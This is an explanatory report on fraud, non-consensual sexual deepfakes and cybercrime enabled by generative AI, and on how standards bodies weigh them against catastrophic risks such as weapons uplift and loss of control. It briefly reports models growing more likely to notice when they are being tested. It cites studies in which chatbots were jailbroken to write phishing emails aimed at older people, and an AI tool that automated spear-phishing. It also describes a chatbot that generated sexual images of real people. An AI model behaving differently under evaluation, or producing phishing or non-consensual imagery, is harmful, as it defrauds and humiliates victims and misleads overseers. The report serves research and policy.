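# Present-day harms from generative AI and how standards bodies weigh them against long-term risks

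## What are the harms, who writes the standards, and what does weighing mean?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. Hundreds of millions of people use it for ordinary work. Criminals use it to defraud people, make fake sexual images of them, and break into computers and extort money. Many researchers and governments also worry that more capable models could help someone build a biological weapon or escape human control. The organisations that write technical standards for AI have to divide limited staff and time between current crimes and possible future disasters.

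### What a generative model does for a criminal

Most generative models are neural networks, which consist of many simple calculating units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Nobody writes the model's rules by hand. Instead, the developer runs huge numbers of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts, gives the example of a model trained on 19th-century romantic poetry, which can recognise a new poem in that style and also write one. Similarly, a voice-cloning tool uses a recording of one person to produce speech that person never spoke. Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can then run such an "open-weight" model privately and remove its safeguards, and the developer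 cannot recall it.

Generative AI helps criminals mainly by saving them labour. *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024), a public warning from the FBI, lists the uses by medium. With generated text, one fraudster can run many fake social media profiles and write to more targets, without the grammatical mistakes that used to expose foreign scammers. Generated images supply profile photographs, forged driving licences and police credentials, disaster scenes for fake charities, and fake pornographic pictures for blackmailing the person shown. A caller with a cloned voice can pose as a relative who urgently needs money, or get into someone else's bank account. Generated video lets a fraudster appear on a live call as a company executive, or offer false proof that an online sweetheart exists.

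None of these crimes is new, and the FBI notes that making synthetic content is not in itself illegal. AI makes the crimes cheaper to commit and the old advice to trust your ears much less useful. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. Fakes that combine video, sound and text seem to be easier to spot. Such material is usually called a "deepfake", an image, video or voice recording made or altered with AI to show a real person doing or saying what they did not. One technical response is software that tries to detect deepfakes. Another is provenance data, information attached to a file that records where it came from and whether AI made or changed it.

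### Present-day harms and catastrophic risks

In this report, a present-day harm is one that is already happening to identifiable people and that someone can at least partly count. Three such harms matter for AI standards bodies.

Fraud is the most familiar harm. Europol, the EU's police agency, calls fraud schemes the fastest-growing area of organised crime in its *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) 2026* (2026). It singles out investment fraud, particularly with cryptocurrencies, and business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to divert a payment. It also reports that fraudsters use generative AI to tailor their approach to each victim.

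Non-consensual intimate imagery, or NCII, means sexual or nude images of a person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. The main concern here is images made by AI. Often the maker needs only a "nudify" app, which turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The victims are overwhelmingly women and girls, and schools have reported pupils doing this to their classmates. Detection helps less here than it does with fraud such as voice-clone scams, which fail once the victim knows the voice is fake, because a sexual image can humiliate its subject even if every viewer knows that AI made it.

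The remaining group is other cybercrime, which covers hacking, malicious software, and extortion that depends on them. The best-known form is ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Europol observed more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025, and noted that gangs increasingly threaten to publish stolen data instead of locking it. Criminal groups and attackers with links to states both use general-purpose AI, though it is harder to determine how much it helps them.

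The other side of the comparison is catastrophic risk, the possibility of an event with very large losses, say more than a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in damage. Standards bodies and governments are mostly concerned with three such risks.

- **Weapons.** A model might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The key notion is uplift: how much more harm a person can do with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have had, such as a search engine and a library. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Knowledge is only part of the job, and Bengio and colleagues consider it hard to tell how far the difficulty of getting materials still holds people back.
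- **Large cyberattacks.** These are attacks on the scale of a power grid or a hospital system, as opposed to a single firm's files.
- **Loss of control.** AI systems would operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence from before December 2025, that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in the relevant areas. Models had also become more likely to notice when they were being tested, which makes a reassuring test result worth less.

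Present-day harms and long-term risks are supported by different kinds of evidence. Evidence of deepfake crime comes from victims, police reports and incident databases, though it is patchy. For weapons and loss of control, researchers rely more on laboratory studies, modelling and theoretical argument. People usually compare the two by expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. On that measure, a very unlikely catastrophe can outweigh a common crime, but only if there is a defensible estimate of the catastrophe's probability.

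Present and catastrophic harms can overlap, because "present" refers to timing and "catastrophic" to size, and a harm already under way can grow. Cybercrime is the obvious example. The skills a gang uses to break into a small company's network also help it break into a power company's, and Europol reports that groups seeking to cause disruption increasingly use criminal networks as proxies for intrusions and ransomware attacks. Fraud can also help hackers, as when a criminal uses a cloned voice to persuade a system administrator to hand over login details. Bengio and colleagues put deepfake crime and biological weapons under the same heading of "emerging risks", and say that some of these are already materialising. A body that works on cyberattacks could therefore fairly claim to be working on both present and catastrophic harms.

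### Three kinds of body

A standards body is an organisation that writes agreed technical rules or test methods, called standards. A standard might specify how to measure a system's accuracy or what records a company must keep. Three kinds of organisation shape AI standards, but only two are standards bodies in this sense.

The formal bodies are those whose whole business is standards. The international ones include the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes AI standards jointly with ISO, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. Europe's three recognised bodies are CEN, CENELEC (its sister body for electrical engineering) and ETSI, which grew out of telecommunications. Committees of outside experts draft the standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*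 on AI standards, CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021, with members from industry, academia and civil society who apply through their national standards bodies. European committees can adopt an international standard whole, and prefer to build on one where it fits. But the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how an organisation manages its AI, do not match those in the EU's AI Act, so the Commission asked for a new standard.

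Government measurement institutes come from a different tradition, that of weights, measures and laboratory methods. The American institute is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), founded in 1901 and part of the Department of Commerce. NIST publishes its own guidance and sends experts to the formal bodies' committees. It also coordinates the government's standards work with that of private industry but, according to the Standards Portal, a reference site, does not control what other federal agencies do about standards.

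Safety or security institutes, the newest of these bodies, are government organizations that test advanced AI models, often by agreement with the developer and sometimes before release. Britain has the AI Security Institute. The American institute is part of NIST, itself a standards body, so the two kinds of body overlap. It began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI". The Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* prints the order in full. Such institutes do not issue formal standards, but the tests they devise can become the methods that standards later prescribe, and CAISSI's stated tasks include helping industry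 develop voluntary standards.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

Almost all of these documents are voluntary, so ignoring an ISO standard does not in itself trigger an inspection. Several things can still make a standard hard to refuse in practice.

NIST's *Documentary Standards* (2024) describes a US law, the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act, that directs federal agencies to adopt voluntary consensus standards wherever possible instead of inventing their own. Governments are large customers, and once an agency writes such a standard into its purchasing terms, a supplier who wants the business has to meet it. Private contracts work the same way. A bank buying an AI system can require the seller to hold ISO/IEC 42001 certification, and the seller then owes compliance to the bank whether or not a statute requires it. Standards have a weaker and slower effect through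 the courts. A judge deciding whether a company took reasonable care may look at published standards as evidence of what careful companies do, although following one rarely settles the case.

The European route is the strongest. According to the European Ombudsman, the EU has tended since 1985 to confine product laws to "essential" requirements and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards. The Commission asks CEN, CENELEC or ETSI for a standard, and their committees write it while Commission officials observe. The Commission then checks the text against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal of the European Union. A company that follows the cited standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities must assume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. Using the standard is optional,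 but a company that doesn't use it must show in another way that its product complies.

The AI Act got its first harmonised standard only recently. According to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, on quality management for AI providers, on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard belongs to a set for "high-risk" systems, meaning those that could do significant harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The key examples are systems used in critical infrastructure, hiring and law enforcement.

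Those examples include neither nudify apps nor models that can provide dangerous information about pathogens. The Commission relies on a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which carries no presumption of conformity. The EU legislated directly on intimate imagery. An amending law of July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), prohibits AI systems that generate such imagery without consent, and also postpones the high-risk duties that the harmonised standards support. Harmonised standards, Europe's most powerful kind, have so far mainly covered problems such as biased hiring software rather than deepfake crime or catastrophic risks.

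### Where the weighing happens

Here, a standards body weighs harms whenever it makes a choice that gives one harm more of its attention than another, even unintentionally. It makes such choices when it defines its scope, lists risk categories, sets thresholds for action, builds tests, and allocates staff and money. Standards bodies rarely, if ever, assign explicit weights to harms.

**Scope** comes first because a harm outside it gets no weight. NIST's mission page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, directs evaluations of national security risks to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". That list omits fraud and intimate imagery. The *International AI Safety Report* is not a standard, but it shows how a change of scope can remove harms from consideration. The 2025 edition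 covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the 2026 edition dropped them to concentrate on emerging risks and left the rest to other assessments, such as a United Nations panel's.

**Risk categories** determine what people look for within that scope. Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Under malicious use, they cover criminal deepfakes in one section and biological and chemical weapons in another, which ensures that both are considered but does not rank them. Category labels can also mislead readers, because documents define them differently. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" to mean the effects of AI's spread through society, such as lost jobs, while EU law on general-purpose AI uses the term for large-scale risks that arise from the most capable models.

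**Thresholds** are the points at which a body expects somebody to act, by adding a safeguard or holding back a release. If a threshold is set by the damage from a single event, a million small frauds will never cross it, however large their total damage. The standard of proof can also differ between harms. The developers who added safeguards in 2025 had no attack to point to, but acted because they could not rule out that their models would help with weapons. Someone who asks for action against deepfake fraud may instead have to show how common it is, and good figures are scarce. Bengio and colleagues call a general form of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof can leave people exposed.

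**Tests** give standards bodies a numerical measure of a possible harm. An institute that has built a good test of hacking ability can ask every developer to run it. Standards tend to mention a harm without a test only as a concern in the introduction. But a poor test may be little better than none. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, deepfake detectors performed about 50% worse on real-world deepfakes than on the usual benchmarks.

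**Staff and money** are the hardest to see from outside. NIST's AI consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that advises on measurement, had about 280 members when NIST reorganised it in May 2026. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists six new task groups, including one for chemical and biological security. None is named for fraud or sexual imagery, although the group on "risks and impacts" could take them up. The groups' names are weak evidence of where effort goes, and NIST had published no records of the consortium's meetings or results. In the formal standards bodies, much depends on who can afford to send an expert to the committee. The European Commission says its StandICT programme has paid over €7 million to more than 900 European standards experts, across all of information technology.

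## How much fraud do generative models enable?

The best official count comes from the FBI. Americans mentioned AI in about 2% of the internet crime complaints they filed with it in 2025, and those complaints accounted for about 4% of the reported losses. AI was probably involved in much more fraud than that, because victims often cannot tell when it has been used. There is much less evidence on how much fraud AI adds to what would have happened without it.

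### Where AI enters a fraud

To defraud a particular person, a criminal first researches where the target works, who gives them orders and what they would find plausible. Anyone with a search engine could already do this, but it took time, so it made sense only for targets worth the trouble. A language model that can search the web can do this research for every name on a list.

According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), investment scammers use AI to quickly generate thousands of conversations, each of which looks unique to its recipient. Criminals who impersonate company executives use chatbots to write official-sounding emails. If the target hesitates and wants proof, they may follow up with a cloned voice or a fake video. The FBI also describes online job interviews with fake applicants whose lips do not match the sound, or whose faces stay still on screen while a cough is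 heard. These applicants generally seem to want access to the employer's network more than the salary. Criminals also forge documents and pictures, such as an altered photograph offered as proof of life in a kidnapping that never took place.

Few frauds need every step. A romance scam, for example, can run for months on text alone. Criminals who use AI also still have to get the money out before somebody freezes it. The US consumer protection agency, the FTC (2025), reports that in 2024 an FBI team and its partner banks froze $469 million of the $651.5 million at stake in 2,651 incidents.

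### The Arup video call

The best-known deepfake fraud against a company took place in Hong Kong in January 2024. An employee in a multinational's finance department received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer (CFO) in Britain, saying that a secret transaction had to go through. Fortune (2024) reported that the employee was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside after a video call with deepfakes of the CFO and other staff.

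On the call he received instructions to make 15 transfers to five bank accounts. He sent a total of HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) over a week, according to the South China Morning Post, which cites the police. Dezeen reports that he discovered the fraud when he raised the matter with head office. According to Hong Kong Free Press (2024), the police received a report on 29 January and described the case to the press the following Sunday, without at first naming the victim. In May the company was identified as Arup, the engineering firm behind the Sydney Opera House. Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m* quotes Arup's confirmation that "fake voices and images were used". Arup also said that none of its internal systems had been compromised.

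The criminals did not need to break into anything. The employee was right to doubt the message, but he was reassured by seeing and hearing his colleagues, which would have been a sensible check a few years earlier. Calling the finance chief on a number from the company directory would probably have exposed the fraud. Requiring a second person to approve large transfers might have exposed it too.

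One case cannot show how common such calls are, especially one that is famous partly because it was so unusual. A single large fraud can also distort the statistics. In one week, Arup lost nearly as much as American businesses reported losing to AI-related email compromise in all of 2025, about $30 million.

### What the FBI counted in 2025

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes complaints from the public. In 2025 it received 1,008,597 of them, with reported losses of $20.877 billion. That year it tracked AI for the first time and found 22,364 complaints that mentioned it, with reported losses of $893 million. These made up 2.2% of complaints and 4.3% of losses.

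The table lists the main types of crime. The two right-hand columns show the average loss per complaint, first for complaints that mention AI and then for all complaints of that type.

| Type of crime | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses in those complaints ($ million) | Mean loss, AI mentioned ($) | Mean loss, all complaints of the type ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 632.0 | 145,000 | 119,000 |
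| Business email compromise | 135 | 30.3 | 224,000 | 123,000 |
| Tech or customer support | 574 | 19.5 | 34,000 | 45,000 |
| Confidence or romance | 626 | 19.0 | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| Personal data breach | 1,204 | 18.8 | 16,000 | 19,000 |
| Employment | 691 | 12.6 | 18,000 | 15,000 |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 7.1 | 27,000 | 25,000 |
| Extortion | 1,764 | 2.9 | 1,700 | 1,400 |
| All complaints | 22,364 | 893.3 | 40,000 | 21,000 |

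The FBI's breakdown by type covers only about 13,500 of the 22,364 complaints, but about $799 million of the $893 million in reported losses.

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses. Most of the money seems to have gone through cryptocurrency, since complaints that mention both AI and cryptocurrency total $659 million. Victims reported losing only a little over $5 million to "distress" scams, such as a grandchild's cloned voice begging for bail money, though these scams get far more publicity. People aged 60 and over reported $352 million in AI-related losses, or 39% of the total.

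Complaints that mention AI involve about $40,000 on average, compared with $21,000 for complaints in general. Most of the gap comes from the mix of crimes rather than from AI making frauds bigger. Investment fraud, which involves large sums whether or not anyone uses AI, makes up 19% of complaints that mention AI but 7% of all complaints.

Among complaints that the FBI assigned to a type, those mentioning AI had a mean loss of about $59,000, against $26,000 for all of them. A rough correction for fraud type explains most of this gap. If the loss in each AI complaint had equaled the average for its type, the AI mean would still have been about $49,000. The remaining $10,000 need not be due to AI. Somebody who has lost $300,000 has more reason than somebody who has lost $300 to go back over the messages, work out that a video was fake, and say so in the complaint. Criminals may also save their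 more elaborate methods for richer targets. In romance and tech support fraud, the complaints mentioning AI had a lower mean loss than complaints overall.

### From 893 million to 6.3 billion dollars

Most victims never complain to the FBI, so true losses must be larger than reported ones. The most widely quoted estimate of the gap comes from the Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026). It starts from a survey in which 14% of fraud victims had told the police, and assumes that reported losses are likewise 14% of true losses. It therefore multiplies reported losses by about 7.1 (1/0.14). In a July update, the Consumer Federation of America applied this multiplier to the FBI's 2025 data and estimated losses of $148.2 billion for all internet crime and $6.3 billion for the AI-related part.

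The 14% is the share of victims who went to the police, but the calculation should use their share of the money lost. *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* (Morgan, 2021), a bulletin from the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, found that victims who went to the police had lost $3,440 on average, while those who did not had lost $700. The first group made up only a seventh of the victims but had lost $1.46 billion of the $3.25 billion total, or 45%. Using 45% gives a multiplier of 2.2 and reduces the $6.3 billion estimate to about $2.0 billion. The Consumer Federation concedes that people with larger losses may report more often but argues that no established national estimate reliably measures the difference, although the bulletin that supplied its 14% includes a table comparing the two groups' losses.

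I would not put much weight on the 2.2 either.

The survey dates from 2017 and covers only fraud against individuals, so it misses business email compromise. It also included too few victims of investment fraud for Morgan to publish their losses separately, and investment fraud accounted for most of the AI-related losses. Telling the police is also different from filing a complaint with IC3. Only 10% of victims had contacted any federal consumer agency, a category that includes IC3 in the survey, and using that figure would raise the multiplier further.

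Other evidence supports both lower and higher estimates. The Consumer Federation cites a 2025 Pew Research Center poll in which 26% of people who had lost money to an online scam said they had contacted the police. Used in the same way, that rate would give $3.4 billion. The FTC describes a study that checked how many customers from nine of the agency's fraud cases appeared in its complaints database. About 2% did in cases where the average loss was under $1,000, and 6.7% did where it was higher. At 6.7%, the $893 million becomes $13 billion. But none of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, so the study doesn't show how often people report the very large losses that make up most of the AI total.

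The FTC estimates that fraud of all kinds cost older Americans between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion in 2024, depending on the assumptions about under-reporting. The number of victims is also uncertain. The Bureau of Justice Statistics survey found 3.0 million in 2017, while an FTC survey for the same year, summarised in Security Magazine's *40 Million U.S. Adults Were Victims of Fraud in 2017*, found about 40 million under a broader definition.

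The $6.3 billion figure therefore falls within a plausible range of roughly $2 billion to $13 billion, but it is not the cautious minimum that the Consumer Federation of America takes it to be. The federation's press release, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), also wrongly says that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion". The $148.2 billion total already includes those losses, because AI is only a label on some of the complaints it counts.

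### Why the count may be too low, and too high

Multipliers of this kind don't account for victims who complain but never realise that AI was involved. AI's share of losses stays at 4.3% whichever multiplier is used.

The FBI thinks many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. It infers this from the gap between the $632 million in investment complaints that mentioned AI and the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams overall. That may well be right, but the same gap would appear if most scammers did not use AI. A better reason to suspect an undercount is that someone who falls for a fluent email has no way of finding out whether AI wrote it, whereas Arup's employee eventually learned that his colleagues on the screen were fake.

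The count may be too high, partly because the FBI includes any complaint whose information "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". A complaint from someone who invested in a fake "AI trading" platform could therefore count even if a person wrote every message.

The second reason, which matters more, is that the whole loss counts as AI-related even if AI added nothing to it. If a romance scammer who used to write his own messages has a chatbot write them, and takes the same $20,000 from the same victim, the full $20,000 is counted. Measuring uplift requires comparing fraud committed with the model to fraud committed without it, which complaint forms don't allow.

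Security companies publish many statistics that seem to fill the gap, but most are weak evidence. The companies sell protection against the threat they are measuring, and they usually see only their own customers. A 900% rise in deepfake attempts can mean a rise from two to twenty. Figures also change as companies repeat them. KnowBe4's *Americans Lose an Estimated $148 Billion to Scams Each Year* (2026), a blog post from a seller of security training, reports that losses rose 22% in a year, but the Consumer Federation's own figure is 25.8%. The 22% looks like the Consumer Federation's figure for cryptocurrency losses, 21.93%, applied to the wrong total.

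### Experiments on phishing and cloned voices

Unlike complaints, experiments allow this comparison, at least for one step of a fraud. Phishing, or sending messages that trick people into clicking a link or giving up their details, is the easiest to study. Researchers send volunteers different kinds of email and count the clicks.

In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), Heiding, Schneier and colleagues tested phishing emails on 112 participants. Generic emails drew clicks from 19–28% of recipients, emails by GPT-4 from 30–44%, and emails that people wrote using a set of rules for exploiting human habits from 69–79%. A year later, in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues built an AI tool that matched human experts. It researched each target online and then wrote a personal email without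 human help. In a test on 101 people, 12% clicked on generic emails, 54% on emails by human experts, 54% on emails by the tool, and 56% on emails by the tool with a human editor. The tool's research was accurate and useful for 88% of targets.

With about 25 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points between the tool and the experts, but the gap between either of them and the generic emails is too wide to be chance. Click rates also don't measure how many people would go on to pay, and investment fraud, where the largest losses occur, takes weeks of conversation after the first click.

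Older people have been studied less. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen got several chatbots to write phishing emails despite their safeguards, and sent a selection to 108 older volunteers. About 11% fell for them. This shows that AI-written phishing works on older people, but not whether it works better than human-written phishing, because the study gives no rate for human-written emails sent to the same people.

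Listeners often mistake synthetic voices for real ones. In *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (2023), Mai and colleagues played real and synthetic speech to 529 people, who spotted the fakes 73% of the time. Hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), by Barrington, Cooper and Farid, tested newer clones and found that listeners identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time, when guessing would be right half the time. These listeners knew that some of the voices might be fake and had nothing at stake. A frightened grandparent on a bad phone line would probably do worse but, unlike them, could ask a question that only the real grandchild could answer.

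### How much of the loss does AI add?

The money lost to a type of fraud is the number of people contacted, multiplied by the share who pay and by the average payment. The phishing experiments bear on the share who pay, and they suggest that AI now does about as well as a skilled human. If so, a criminal who already wrote excellent emails gains little persuasive power from AI but can reach more people. Someone used to have to research and write each personalized email, so bulk fraudsters sent generic ones and accepted a low success rate. AI lets them send personalized emails to everybody. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues estimated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable for large audiences, though they calculated this from costs and did not observe criminals' income.

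There are reasons to expect less than that in practice. Many of the cryptocurrency investment scams that cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025 come from compounds in Southeast Asia where, the FBI reports, criminal enterprises force trafficked people to work. Labour-saving software is worth less to these enterprises because they pay so little for labour. Fraudsters who can write to ten times as many people also still have to move the money they steal, and people may become warier as they receive more scams.

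Total fraud losses don't settle how much generative AI contributes. Losses reported to the FBI's IC3 rose by about 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, nearly all of it before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They then rose by 21%, 33% and 26% in the next three years. The fastest percentage growth came before ChatGPT, but the two largest dollar increases were in 2024 and 2025, so the figures can be used to argue for or against a large AI effect. British data slightly strengthen the case against one. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, counted £1.17 billion stolen through payment fraud in 2024, almost the same as the year before, while losses reported to IC3 rose by a third. The two series measure different things, and UK Finance does not sort its cases by whether the criminal used AI. But British fraudsters had the same chatbots and voice-cloning tools as everyone else, so a large effect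 from AI alone ought to have appeared in both countries.

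## How common is AI-made sexual imagery of real people, and what does it do to them?

In a survey of adults in Australia, Britain and the United States, 7% said that somebody had made, shared or threatened to share an AI-generated sexual image of them since they turned 18. Estimates for teenagers range from about 4% to 36%. Researchers know more about the supply of these images, because the tools are on public websites and in app stores, and because a chatbot posted millions of such images on a large social network over two weeks around New Year 2026.

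### What the tools do and how they find customers

The first sexual deepfakes took some skill, since the maker had to gather many pictures of the target and train a model on them. People with no skill can now use apps to make them quickly and cheaply, often from one photograph of a face, as Bernard explains in *New Study Examines Features and Policies for 29 AI ‘Undressing’ Apps* (2025). Developers build nudify apps specifically to make these images. Most people probably use face-swapping apps for fun, but these apps can also put someone's face on a naked body. A general chatbot that edits pictures will follow almost any written request that its developer has not blocked.

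The fullest survey of "nudify" tools comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that had funding from Britain's AI Security Institute. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found 181 websites where a visitor could upload a picture of a real person and get back a sexualised one. Together the sites drew an average of 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, and the busiest drew 9 million. Of the 163 sites accessible in the UK, two checked that visitors were adults.

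The forty million figure can't be taken as the number of people making fake nudes, because someone who tries five sites is probably counted five times, some visitors leave without making anything, and the list includes general face-swap and photo-editing tools that people also use innocently. The market has very likely grown since 2023, when the research company Graphika counted 24 million monthly visitors to 34 providers, but the two counts cover such different lists that we can't calculate a growth rate from them.

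About half the visits to the ten busiest sites came from people who went straight to the address, and a quarter came from search engines. Social media supplied 3.6%, or 5.8 million visits in three months, mostly from mainstream platforms, led by YouTube and X. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue also found more than 600 identical advertisements for nudify tools that ran on Facebook and Instagram in Britain between April and July 2025, although Meta, which owns both platforms, had promised to act against such promotion. Many sites pay commission to outsiders who send them customers. Sites usually offer a few free images, then sell credits or a subscription, and a picture can cost as little as a dollar. Some display the logos of familiar payment companies, but the researchers did not check whether those services worked there and saw no evidence that the companies knew.

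Apple and Google ban nudify apps from their stores but have trouble keeping them out. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, found 55 on Google Play and 47 on Apple's store. Android Authority reports that Google then removed 31 and Apple 25. *Dangerous by Design*, the watchdog's follow-up, searched both stores for seven terms such as "nudify" and "face swap" and tested the top ten results for each. Roughly 40% of the apps could show women nude or barely dressed, according to IBTimes UK, and many had age ratings that let children download them. 404 Media noted that the top result in three of the Apple searches was a paid advertisement for a nudify app. By June, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that the same kinds of search no longer turned up such apps.

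Removing apps by name or description misses many that can make fake nudes, because they never mention it. Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, collected 420 apps that came up in searches for "face swap" and tested the 155 that ran properly and let the user supply both pictures. They used AI-generated images of people who do not exist. Of the apps tested, 109 (70%) made fake nudes, and Indicator adds that another 16 refused some attempts and allowed others. The share that made fake nudes was 80% on Apple's store and 59% on Google's. None of the apps described itself as a nudify app, though 404 Media's *Apple’s Huge “Dual Use” Face Swap App Problem Is Not Going Away* found that some face swap apps look harmless in the store and advertise fake nudes elsewhere.

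The 70% applies only to apps with the relevant feature. The 109 apps make up 26% of everything the search returned. The test also measured what the apps allow rather than what people do with them, so it shows how easy the abuse has become but can't be used to estimate how many people suffer it.

### How many adults say it has happened to them

Nicola Henry of RMIT University in Australia and colleagues, including a researcher at Google, surveyed 7,230 adults in Australia, the UK and the US in July 2024. Google paid for the study. HealthDay (2026) gives the breakdown behind the 7%: slightly more than 4% of respondents said somebody had created such an image of them, about 4% said somebody had shared one, and just under 4% said somebody had threatened to. Many reported more than one of these. Of all respondents, 3.2% admitted doing something of the kind to another person.

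Figures were much lower in an earlier survey. Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, surveyed over 16,000 people in ten countries, of whom 2.2% reported being victims and 1.8% perpetrators. The two surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, and the 7% includes people who received only a threat, so the figures don't show that the abuse tripled. The 2.2% is better compared with the 4% who said somebody had created an image, though even that comparison is loose.

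Men reported more abuse than women. HealthDay reports that over 10% of men and under 4% of women said such images had been created of them. Those rates average about 7%, which is too high if only about 4% of all respondents reported creation, so they probably describe abuse of any kind. The higher rate among men seems to contradict the evidence that such images overwhelmingly target women and girls. Nudify sites advertise with pictures of women, and in 2025 girls appeared in 97% of the AI-made child abuse images for which Britain's main hotline recorded a sex.

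Both can be true, partly because a survey counts each victim once, while a count of images gives more weight to people whom many strangers target, above all famous women. Daffalla and colleagues cite a finding that 94% of the people in deepfake pornography work in entertainment, and hardly any of them will be in a survey sample of 7,230.

Also, victims can report only imagery they know about. A blackmailer has to tell his victim about the image, but a woman whose picture is shared on a private forum may never find out. Sexual extortion particularly targets teenage boys, and if that pattern continues into adulthood, it would raise reported rates more among men than among women. It would also fit the survey's finding that 56% of victims knew the person responsible only online.

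Some of the answers may also be unreliable. When an experience is rare, a few people who tick boxes carelessly or as a joke can make up a large share of those who report it. If 3% of respondents did that, they could account for nearly half of a 7% result. Nothing published about the survey shows that young men did this more than others. But 12% of the male victims said they found the image funny, against 4% of the women, and 11% said they were "OK with it", against 1%. The male group therefore seems to include many people who had a milder experience in mind.

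Among people who reported abuse, women were more likely than men to react negatively (about 88% against 71%) and to feel depressed (43% against 26%), sad (33% against 11%) and afraid for their safety (42% against 18%). Even so, on this survey's numbers, the abuse made roughly equal shares of all men and women fear for their safety. If 10% of men were victims and 18% of those were afraid, that is 1.8% of all men, and the same calculation gives about 1.7% for women. If women are less likely than men to know about images made of them, the survey understates women's share of the harm.

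The fieldwork, done in July 2024, also came before video tools became good and well before the Grok episode, so present rates are probably higher. Self-report can understate perpetration, since people have an obvious motive to keep quiet. *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2026) used the same survey to study the people who make and view such images. According to PsyPost, perpetrators often regarded what they had done as a joke. People who see it that way may not think a question about abuse applies to them.

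### Teenagers

For *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents*, Steel (2026) surveyed 557 Americans aged 13 to 17 in January 2025. Of these, 55% said they had used a nudify tool to create at least one image, and 54% said they had received one. In addition, 36% said someone had made such an image of them without their consent, and 33% said someone had shared one without consent.

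In the body of the paper, the 55% is the share who had made a nude image of *themselves*. That may be unwise, and may even be a crime under American law, but it is not abuse of another person. The figure for victims is the 36%.

There are good reasons to doubt that figure too. Steel calls the survey nationally representative, but the company that ran it filled quotas from a paid panel instead of drawing people at random. It showed 9,098 parents the consent form, with the full list of questions, and 967 agreed. Steel acknowledges that the children of those who agreed may differ from the rest. Relaxed parents may have been more likely to agree, or parents who already knew of an incident. Of the 936 teenagers who then started the survey, 264, more than a quarter, turned out to be outside the age range, which casts doubt on the panel's reliability.

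The pattern of answers is also strange. Steel found no significant difference between 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds, or between teenagers who answered alone and the one in five who had a parent in the room. A sample this size would miss small differences, but one would expect large ones. He also cites a review of earlier studies in which about 15% of young people had created ordinary sexual pictures of themselves. It is hard to believe that more than three times that share had used a nudify app to do so.

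Kate Chaney's *AI now used in one in four cases* (2026), a notice on an Australian politician's website, summarises the Australian Cybercrime Observatory's early-2026 survey of 1,894 people aged 16 to 18. At least one in 25 had experienced online sexual victimisation involving AI before turning 18, or had a close friend who had. This result is about a ninth of Steel's, even though the survey took place a year later and its question also covered friends. A study by UNICEF and partners in 11 countries also found that one child in 25 was a victim over a single year in the worst-affected countries, and estimated 1.2 million victims across all 11.

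The true rate for American teenagers is probably much closer to 4% than to 36%, but even 4% would be about one pupil in every classroom.

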